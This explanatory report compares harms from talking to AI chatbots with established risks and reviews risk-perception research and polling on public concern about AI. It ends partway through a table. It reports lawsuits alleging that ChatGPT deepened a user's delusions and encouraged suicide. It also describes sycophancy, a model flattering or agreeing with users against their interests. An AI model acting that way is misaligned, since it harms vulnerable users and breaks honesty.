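# Weighing harms from talking to AI chatbots against established risks when setting safety priorities

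## What is being compared

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Other companies, including Replika and Character.AI, market their chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Over the past few years, families, clinicians and journalists have linked conversations with chatbots to suicides, delusions, emotional dependence and loss of skill. These are examples of AI interaction harms, which are harms to a person that arise from talking to or relying on an AI system. People who set safety priorities have to divide their attention between these harms and established risks, which are dangers with a longer record of evidence or institutional attention. Established risks include dangers outside AI, such as alcohol and bullying, as well as dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons misuse.

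Harms from talking to chatbots and more established risks compete for limited staff and money. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model encourages delusions has less time to test whether it can write malware. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, an executive who would anticipate how its models might do harm, and the one job covered both kinds of risk. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named the effect of models on mental health among the challenges. Fortune (2025) quoted the same post on cyberattacks, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves.

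Governments also have to weigh the risk of leaving visible harms alone against the risk of legislating with untested remedies. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The commission weighed both risks and favored legislation.

### Three kinds of harm

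An acute harm is a crisis, such as a suicide or suicide attempt, a psychotic episode (a loss of contact with reality), or an act of violence. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a lawsuit against OpenAI by a Californian with bipolar disorder who told ChatGPT about his delusions. He alleges that the chatbot deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother makes a comparable allegation about her daughter's death.

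Most of the public record on acute harm consists of allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. According to Moen's (2026) case-by-case reading of the dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026. Some companies have settled, but a settlement doesn't show whether the allegations were true.

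Chronic harms, mainly dependence and isolation, build up over weeks or months. When the companion app Soulmate suddenly shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The shutdown could only hurt people who had already come to depend on the app. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and distinguishes how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens to them as a result. The study examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviour that pointed to emotional overreliance, such as deferring important judgements to the chatbot or having difficulty breaking off, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, while visible harm appeared in 10.5%. Counting the behaviour as harm would make the total six times too large in this sample. The donors were volunteers,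 so neither percentage describes users in general, and a transcript will miss harm that the user never mentions to the chatbot.

Cognitive or moral harms affect what people can do for themselves and whether their choices are their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked at the company. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them. Among people who had sent AI-drafted messages, some came back with regrets, saying "it wasn't me". This is a harm even though nobody fell ill, because a person said something important to someone else and afterwards did not recognise it as their own.

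Severe cases of this sort appear rare. The most common severe pattern, in which a conversation could badly distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what users did next. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which makes complaints a poor way to find the problem.

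Lost skill belongs here too, though it is not always a loss worth worrying about. Most people who navigate by satellite never miss the ability to steer by the stars, which is the example Sharma and colleagues give of a skill that can go without any loss of control over one's life. Medicine supplies a less comfortable one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, cite a study of clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months. Their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. (The tool was a diagnostic aid rather than a chatbot, so the finding shows that reliance can erode a skill, and leaves open how much chatbots do so.)

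Other taxonomies sort the harms differently. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* has 11 groups, including loss of privacy and exposure to sexual content. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from social media commentary, groups dependency, anxiety about AI, grief for a lost companion and acute crises under psychological distress. At a workshop described in Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, participants asked for clearer taxonomies that separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms behind them and from the social setting. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is one such mechanism. It might deepen one user's delusion and merely worsen another's judgement about a quarrel with a friend.

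Sorting harms by outcome is useful in practice because each group leaves different evidence. A death certificate records a suicide, even if it has no field for chatbot use. Researchers can detect dependence by surveying the same users over several months. A message that its sender regrets leaves no official record.

### Two comparisons that need different tools

"Are chatbots a serious danger compared with others?" is really two questions, and people often slide from one to the other.

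One comparison is between chatbots and health risks outside AI, such as alcohol or bullying. People have already come to harm in both cases, so comparing them means counting those people, estimating how many would have come to harm anyway, and converting the result into a common unit. Public health uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health.

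The other comparison is between chatbots and other AI risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Counting works badly here because much of the feared harm has not happened, and the worst of it might happen only once. Even if AI-assisted biological attacks have killed nobody so far, that is weak evidence about the next five years. Assessors instead use the methods that Bengio and colleagues catalogue. In threat modelling, they work out step by step how an attack or failure could happen. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers repeated questionnaires until their views converge. In probabilistic risk assessment, assessors estimate how likely a complex system is to fail in different ways. These methods produce judgements about the future with wide error bars, which cannot be compared directly with a count of last year's hospital admissions.

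The distinction is not completely clear. AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks already have victims, and the harm could in principle be measured in health or financial losses. But Bengio and colleagues note that there is little systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams are.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how rules written for large single incidents can miss harms spread across many users. It lists four categories of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Mental health is not among them, and "harmful manipulation" mainly refers to activities such as influence operations and election interference. The definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If sixty people died by suicide in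 one year, each after a separate series of conversations with a chatbot, the total would exceed 50, but each death would count as a separate incident and fall far below the threshold.

This does not mean that the company ignores such deaths. In describing changes to how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard baseline safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. But the two kinds of danger still have separate tests, and a manager can't use either set to decide whether to move five people from working on one danger to the other. Applying a health ministry's method to biological weapons would be the opposite mistake, because it would give them a score of roughly zero.

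The usefulness of the comparison also depends on who is making it. A health ministry could in principle move money from reducing alcohol harm to reducing chatbot harm. An AI company cannot make people drink less, so the comparison with alcohol can help its staff judge the scale of chatbot harms but is little help in deciding how to assign their time.

### From hazard to priority

Arguments about chatbots often use "hazard", "risk", "burden" and "priority" as if they were the same word. An example with invented numbers separates them.

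Suppose a chatbot agrees with whatever users tell it, including delusions. The *hazard* is what can cause harm, in this case the chatbot's tendency to agree with false beliefs. A hazard only harms people if they encounter it, so we also need to know the *exposure*, which is how many people encounter the hazard, who they are, and for how long. In this example, the exposure might be 100,000 people prone to psychosis who talk to the chatbot regularly for a year.

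*Risk* is the chance that exposure leads to a particular harm. Suppose that 22 in every 1,000 of these users go into hospital with a psychotic episode during the year, and that 20 in every 1,000 would have done so without the chatbot. The risk from the chatbot is then the difference, 2 in 1,000. What would have happened without the exposure is called the counterfactual, and for real chatbots it is the hardest number to get. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use. Where that is so, heavy users will be less well than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

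*Burden* is the total harm across a population. Here it is

100,000 people × 2/1,000 = 200 extra hospital episodes a year,

which an analyst would then weight by how severe the episodes are and how long they last.

Published rankings do not always compare how much harm each technology causes. RISE Health's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* covers the 2026 list from ECRI, a patient safety organisation. ECRI cited rapid adoption, a lack of regulatory oversight and mounting evidence of unsafe or misleading medical guidance. These reasons concern hazard and exposure, and do not establish that chatbots injure more patients than other health technologies do. The ranking also addresses bad medical advice, not dependence or delusion.

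*Priority* is how strongly a problem deserves the next hour of staff time or the next pound of funding. Burden affects priority but does not determine it. Suppose three engineers could retrain the agreeable chatbot within a year, which would prevent half of the 200 episodes. Another hazard causes 2,000 episodes a year, but the best plan for the same three engineers would prevent only one in a hundred of those. Retraining the chatbot would prevent 100 episodes a year, while working on the other hazard would prevent 20, even though its burden is ten times as large.

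Funders call this tractability, and it is one reason the problem with the largest burden may not be the highest priority. Another is crowding. If thousands of people already work on the larger problem, three more may change little. Timing also matters, because a small burden that doubles every year can deserve attention before a large one that is shrinking, and a possible catastrophe has no present burden. The burden is still worth calculating because it is the most that prevention can achieve at current levels of exposure. Redesigning the agreeable chatbot cannot prevent more than 200 episodes a year unless more people start using it.

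### How many people use chatbots, and the puzzle this creates

In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. The size of the rise is approximate because the 2024 question was worded differently, asking whether people had ever used a chatbot, and was put only to those who had heard of chatbots.

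Much of this use is mundane. Adults most commonly use chatbots to search for information (42%), and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. A fifth of adults ask them for medical advice. Only 4% use them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, though that 10% is more than 25 million American adults. Most of them probably don't use companion apps. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which people who sought emotional support from AI mostly used general-purpose chatbots, and only 5% used companion products.

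The relevant measure of exposure depends on the harm. For dependence, the 10% and 4% figures are the obvious starting point. Loss of skill is more likely to come from using chatbots for work and search, where the figures are several times larger. Delusions are hard to match to any one figure, because a conversation that begins with a practical question can turn into a different kind of conversation.

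Few severe cases are on record relative to the number of people who use chatbots. JCOTS reports that The New York Times documented over 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within about a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Most users also don't report harm. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults about their relationships, 7% said that chatbots hurt them, 6% said that chatbots helped, and most of the remaining users saw no effect. Concern is nevertheless high, and legislators have acted on it. JCOTS reads the polls as showing that it is rising.

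People may be responding to something other than the number of victims, such as the age of some of them or the strangeness of a machine that talks a person into despair. The number may also be wrong, since it is a newspaper's tally rather than a register, and JCOTS lists incident reporting among the things that commercial chatbots currently lack. Both could be true, but they have different implications for a safety budget. Public alarm is a weak reason to move staff if the count is roughly right, but it may be a better guide than the count if the count misses most of the harm.

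## How researchers measure perceived risk

High public concern about a technology with few known victims was already a puzzle in the 1970s, when the technology was nuclear power. One early approach studied people's behavior rather than their opinions. The engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He concluded from figures on those risks and benefits that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues to ask people directly about risks and benefits in 1978. In their method, which became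 known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate hazards on many qualities, and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few dimensions.

### From ratings to a map

Researchers begin by choosing hazards that differ widely. The best-known early set has 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to bicycles, food colouring and vaccinations. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, gave it to four groups: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional club), and experts in risk assessment.

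Each person put the hazards in order of risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. People also rated every hazard on nine qualities, which go back to the 1978 study:

- voluntariness, or whether people choose to run the risk
- immediacy, or how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
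- controllability, or whether people can control the risk
- familiarity, as opposed to newness
- catastrophic potential, or whether it can kill many people at once
- dread, or how much the thought of it frightens people
- severity, or how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Researchers then average the answers within each group. The averages form a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each quality. The table no longer contains individual respondents' answers, a point the method's critics later stressed.

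The nine columns overlap a good deal. If raters describe a risk as voluntary, for example, they usually also describe it as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the overlaps. With two factors, it approximates the (standardised) score of hazard *i* on quality *j* as

score of *i* on *j* ≈ (*a*ⱼ × *F*ᵢ) + (*b*ⱼ × *G*ᵢ).

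Here *F*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The loadings *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the same for every hazard and measure how closely quality *j* is related to each factor. A computer finds the values that explain as much of the variation as possible, then rotates the axes so that each quality loads mainly on one factor. A researcher then names each factor based on the qualities that load heavily on it.

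Slovic and his colleagues labelled their two factors dread and unknown risk. Dread covers qualities such as how fatal, catastrophic and frightening a risk is, and unknown risk covers qualities such as how new, delayed and poorly understood it is. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) reports that the two factors accounted for between 77% and 84% of the variation in the nine ratings, depending on the group.

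Each hazard can be plotted on a map, with dread along one axis and unknown risk along the other. On a larger map, which Slovic's team built from 18 qualities, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high only on unknown risk, nerve gas and large dams score high only on dread, and bicycles and power mowers score low on both. With the original 30 hazards, voluntariness and controllability correlated with being well understood, but on the larger map they belong to the dread factor.

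### Thirty hazards, four groups

The groups agreed on much but not on nuclear power. The table gives some of the rankings Slovic and colleagues report, from 1 (riskiest) to 30.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Alcoholic beverages | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
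| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' risk scores correlated closely with these estimates, at 0.92 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation was only moderate for the three lay groups, between 0.50 and 0.62.

Ignorance of the death tolls explains little of this, because laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the technical figures. Their judgements of *risk* also reflected other things, above all dread (how frightening a hazard was) and severity (how likely an accident was to be fatal). Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with severity, but almost none with voluntariness (−0.05) or familiarity (0.05). The result for familiarity is a reason to doubt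 that public alarm about a technology arises because it is new. The experts' risk judgements had no relationship with any of the nine qualities.

Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Part of the disagreement was factual. *Rating the Risks* also asked how many people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter of respondents gave answers that implied at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. That estimate was an inference about processes that engineers only partly understood, so the gap between the two figures isn't an exact measure of public error.

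None of the groups was a random sample of Americans, and the lay groups differed from one another. They did not share a single view of nuclear power, which the Active Club's members ranked eighth, below smoking and alcohol.

### Accidents as signals

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later cancers. Yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world, and higher costs for building and running them. At the time, analysts often modelled the harm to society from an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α, with α above 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. For an accident with no deaths, the formula gives zero harm whatever α is.

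Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that an accident can matter as a signal, because people take it as evidence of how likely worse accidents are. A train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's mind about trains, while a small mishap in a genetics laboratory could suggest that nobody has the technology under control.

Slovic and colleagues describe two tests of the idea. In one, 21 women judged ten imaginary accidents. Some killed many people but revealed little new about the hazard, such as a meteorite that hits a stadium and kills 4,000. Others killed few but suggested a new danger, such as a mysterious illness that kills ten workers in a DNA laboratory. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort should go into preventing a recurrence, rose with how informative the accident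 was and were unrelated to the number killed. The study was tiny, and nearly all the informative accidents had low death tolls by design, but if deaths drove worry, that design should have made the link easier to see.

The other test held deaths constant. For each of 30 hazards, 78 students considered an accident that killed one or two people and rated how far it would serve "as a warning signal for society". These ratings correlated at 0.58 with the hazard's position on dread, 0.71 with its position on unknown risk, and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. (The factors are close to independent, so the squares add: 0.58² + 0.71² ≈ 0.92².) The positions came from an earlier set of ratings, which makes the match more convincing. The signal ratings also correlated at 0.94 with ratings of the accident's overall seriousness, but this is less convincing because the same students gave both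 ratings and may have treated them as nearly the same question.

How unfamiliar a hazard was (its "unknown risk") hardly affected how risky people thought it was, but it had a large effect on how much they inferred from a single accident.

### How concern spreads

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how an accident comes to have wider consequences as media, institutions and groups raise or lower concern about the hazard. This process is called social amplification, a metaphor from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens or weakens a signal before passing it on.

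The chain starts with an event such as an accident, a pollution scare or a scientific report. A few people experience it directly, but most learn of it from scientists, public agencies, news organisations, campaigners or friends, who pass on some details, drop others and add their own. Kasperson and colleagues expect concern to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, the presentation is dramatic, or the words used carry strong associations (such as "dump" rather than "disposal site").

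People then interpret the news using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from the groups they belong to. They also consider what the event suggests about future risks, which is its signal value, and may start to avoid a place or product they associate with it. Some stop buying, protest, sue or press for new rules. Other people react to those actions, and the effects spread to firms, industries and places that had nothing to do with the original event.

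After a bacterial contamination, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or. French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. The response to a hazard can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation.

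The public can also show relatively little interest in a serious hazard, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. Experts can contribute to attenuation too. In 1984, amid public worry about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source.

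Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts. Yet calling one response amplified and another attenuated requires a baseline, which in their examples is usually an expert estimate of physical harm. They presented their framework as a first step towards a theory, and left open whether a full theory could predict which events would cause an outcry. The framework can fit either an outcry or indifference after the fact. It is useful for tracing how concern about a hazard grew, but identifying amplification doesn't establish that the concern is excessive.

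### What averaging does to the results

The most persistent criticism of the psychometric paradigm concerns the step at which individual answers become averages. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose that half the variation in each person's risk scores follows a pattern everyone shares, and the other half is personal opinion, carelessness or an odd way of using the scale. A theory that captured the shared pattern perfectly would explain 50% of the variation in one person's scores. Now average the scores of 95 people. The shared half stays at 0.5, while the personal half mostly cancels out and shrinks to 0.5/95, or about 0.005. The same theory now explains

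0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 99%

of the variation, although it is no better at predicting what any one person thinks.

Real data show a similar drop. When Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople one hazard at a time, the average correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, Sjöberg (1996) concluded that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk and called its apparent power a "statistical illusion". Willis and colleagues cite two further studies of individual answers, in which the usual ratings explained an average of 24% and 29% of the variance.

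Sjöberg proposed an alternative. In a representative Swedish sample, attitude to nuclear technology, general sensitivity to risk and a measure of specific risk together explained well over 60% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste. This is a much better fit, but it may be less informative. Someone who dislikes nuclear technology will probably also call its waste dangerous, and the fit alone cannot show which opinion came first, though Sjöberg argued that the attitude does.

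Slovic and colleagues defended the paradigm by pointing out that a correlation across people requires people to differ. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people rate it as riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all rate it as very risky. In 1982, a team led by Gardner avoided this problem by recruiting people who were likely to disagree, including members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group), carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. The correlation between dread and the perceived risk of nuclear power in this group was 0.44.

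Willis and colleagues noticed that the critics had both stopped averaging and switched from asking why people rate one hazard as riskier than another to asking why people rate the same hazard differently. To separate the effects of these changes, they had 30 people rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 qualities, then analysed the same answers in four ways. The table shows how much of the variance in judgements of overall risk the factors from each analysis explained.

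| What the analysis tries to explain | With averaging | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between hazards | 81% | 62% |
| Differences between people | 66% | 48% |

Giving up averaging lowered the figure by 19 percentage points when the aim was to explain differences between hazards. Changing the aim lowered it by about 15. The critics compare the top-left figure in the table with the bottom-right one and attribute the whole 33-point drop to giving up averaging.

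The 62% is somewhat high because Willis and colleagues calculated separate factors for each participant. When they used one common set to predict individual judgements of ecological risk, the average fit was 46%, against 93% for the group's averages. The sample was also small and unusually well educated. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more traditional hazards and qualities. They agreed that averaging inflates the relationships, and again found that the two changes had effects of similar size. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reached a more optimistic conclusion, that the classic factors may also account for differences between people.

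Sjöberg was right that these fits describe groups, and a fit of 80% on average ratings doesn't show how well anyone can predict an individual's fears. His criticism matters less when the question is why a population worries more about one hazard than another, because averages are reasonable data for that question.

### Whether dread and unknown risk always emerge

Factor analysis can only summarise the ratings that researchers chose to collect. When Willis and colleagues asked people to rate 83 environmental hazards on 39 qualities, they found six factors, including damage to ecosystems, harm to people, and effects on the look, sound and smell of a place. Their factor for scientific understanding resembles the unknown risk factor, but the others would have been hard to find with the original nine scales.

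The wording of the scales may also create some of the pattern. Willis and colleagues found similar factors whether they compared hazards or people, and they suspected that the results partly reflect which words people associate with each other. Someone who has just called a hazard "catastrophic" is likely to call it "fatal" too. Other methods give different results. In work that Slovic and colleagues review, people who compared hazards directly put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard qualities were very different. Respondents who described industrial hazards in their own words never mentioned future generations, a concern that had appeared in studies that asked people to rate it.

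*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analysed what Americans thought of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences formed one factor, and ratings of how unknown the risk was to the public and to scientists formed another. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third. These two qualities also moved from one factor to the other between Slovic's smaller and larger maps. The comparison is loose, because a factor analysis of a single disease uses differences between people rather than between hazards. Still, a researcher who includes control and choice in a single "dread" score could miss a distinction that people make.

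Researchers can now also predict perceived risk without asking anyone to rate hazards on a fixed list of qualities. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) covers 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. Its model uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. Some came from patterns in written text and others from the words that people associate with a hazard. Together, the two kinds predicted perceived risk about as well as the classic ratings and reflected differences in emotion and frequency that the ratings did not. The model also works on ordinary text such as news headlines, so researchers can track changes in a hazard's reputation.

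## Whether perceived-risk research explains concern about chatbots

In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 35% of Americans said they were very concerned about AI making mental health problems worse. By spring 2026, 43% said so. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the earlier figure had the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the eight-point rise, though the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

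Concern rose particularly sharply among adults under 30, from 29% to 45%. Over much of the same period, the share of them who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% in August 2025 to 37%. A general aversion to AI is therefore a poor explanation for the group's growing concern.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 39% thought that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought that they do more to help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). The gap was similar for depression (36% against 17%) and much smaller for stress (29% against 22%). Around three in ten were unsure on each question.

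People describe their own experience more favourably. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely and 5%, about 25 people, said chatbots had made them lonelier. Most of the rest had noticed no change or had never used one. This is compatible with the Pew result, because Pew asked about people who use chatbots for support with loneliness, and most users have other reasons. But so few people report being made lonelier that few of those who think chatbots hurt the lonely can be generalising from harm to themselves.

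### Who is worried

Young adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, so they should be the least worried if familiarity reduces worry. Pew's figures suggest that any such effect is weak. Among people who said chatbots either hurt or help lonely users, 68% of adults under 30 chose "hurt", compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was more likely to choose "hurt" when all respondents are counted (49% compared with 32%), but it was also much less likely to be unsure (15% compared with 40%).

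The evidence on gender is less consistent. YouGov found that 48% of women and 38% of men were very concerned about AI and mental health, but Kikuchi and colleagues found modest or no gender differences. This may be because the questions differed. YouGov asked how concerned people were, while Pew asked what people thought chatbots do. Men and women could agree about the effects but differ in how much they worry about them.

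A study of AI at work offers some support for this reading. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians for research published in *PNAS Nexus* and described by Hedrih (2026) in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*. Asked on a ten-point scale whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits, men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, according to NDTV. The researchers also measured general caution by asking people to choose between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000. They attribute the gap between men's and women's ratings mainly to women's greater risk aversion and greater exposure to disruption from AI.

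In an experiment within the survey, participants read about a company adopting generative AI. Women's support dropped more steeply than men's as the stated chance of a net benefit to the workforce fell. Risk aversion could plausibly affect views of chatbots and mental health too, but there is no obvious way that exposure to job loss could. The gap was also only half a point, and the survey dates from November 2023.

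### High concern, or higher than for other AI risks?

A poll must ask about several dangers to show whether people fear one more than the others. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios on how likely, risky and useful they were, and on how positive or negative they were overall. The table gives average ratings for some of the scenarios, on a scale from −100 to +100.

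| Scenario | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| AI destroys humanity | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | 39.8 | −29.8 | −43.5 |
| AI drives cars on its own | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| AI is a family member | 28.7 | −24.4 | −32.3 |
| AI is a conversation partner in elderly care | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |

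Loneliness ranked 32nd out of 71 for risk. Its risk rating was a little above the average of 34.7 and well below those for crime and job losses. However, its rating for overall value was the 11th most negative, tied with the destruction of humanity.

The difference arises because people weigh benefits as well as risks. With ratings written as fractions (so that 39.8 becomes 0.398), the scenario averages roughly follow

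overall value ≈ 0.01 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit.

The formula leaves out a small interaction term that was not statistically significant. Benefit has a larger coefficient than risk. The loneliness and self-driving car scenarios have similar risk ratings, but their overall values are 47 points apart. In the formula, the difference in risk accounts for about 2 of those points and the difference in benefit for about 35. The formula explains 96.5% of the variation between scenarios, but it uses average ratings, which make any such model appear to fit better.

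So the German respondents disliked the idea of AI-induced loneliness more than they feared it. Someone who tells a pollster they are "very concerned" may be expressing either feeling. The wording of a scenario also matters a great deal. Respondents rated an AI conversation partner in elderly care as the third-safest scenario and gave it the second-highest overall value, although an AI that talks to lonely people could also cause the loneliness in the other scenario.

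People's ratings of how risky a scenario was had no significant relationship with how likely they thought it was, so the risk ratings are not forecasts either. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) extends the approach to academic AI experts and reports that their views match the public's in some respects and differ in others. A gap between experts and the public on harms such as loneliness would be hard to interpret, since expertise in AI does not include expertise in mental health.

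Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the original method. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on nine qualities, using seven-point scales. One hazard was generative AI, with ChatGPT as an example. It had the highest score for unknown risk, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media, at 3.56. Its dread score of 4.39 was in the middle of the seven. Its overall risk score was 3.94, above internet browsing (3.38) but below phishing, malware and the theft of identities or passwords, which all scored above 6.

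Workers who dreaded generative AI more also considered it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unknown it seemed to them was almost unrelated to its perceived risk (−0.05). The American studies of the 1970s similarly found that familiarity had little relation to perceived risk. The workers disagreed about generative AI more than about any other hazard, and dread accounts for only about 22% of the variation in their risk ratings for it.

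The comparison is a little unfair because generative AI, unlike phishing, can benefit the people exposed to it. The other hazards also all concerned online security, which probably led people to think about stolen data rather than companionship. Still, both surveys suggest that concern about harm from interacting with AI was high but not exceptional among digital and AI risks. Both predate the rise that YouGov measured, and nobody seems to have since asked one group of people to rank chatbots' effects on mental health against fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks.

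Carbone and colleagues' results may also help explain why people see harm in others' use of chatbots but not in their own. On a scale from −2 (much less at risk than similar people) to +2 (much more), the IT workers rated themselves −1.12 on average and the others −0.56. Most people can't be safer than people like themselves, so these averages suggest optimism. If the same optimism extends to chatbots, users will tend to underreport their own risk, which would explain part of the gap between the Pew and Verasight results.

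### A risk profile for companion chatbots

No study appears to have rated companion chatbots on the nine qualities. *LLMs for health* (2026) measured how much people worried about ten possible risks of health chatbots, such as leaks of private information, and averaged the answers. The average shows how worried people were, but not which qualities of the hazard caused the worry. The profile below is therefore an inference from how people use chatbots and which harms have become public.

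| Quality | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Mostly voluntary | Adults choose to start a conversation |
| Immediacy | Delayed | Dependence builds up over weeks or months |
| Known to those exposed | Poorly | About three in ten Americans are unsure of the effects |
| Known to science | Poorly | Independent testing and incident reporting are lacking |
| Controllability | Seems high | Users can close the app, at least until they depend on it |
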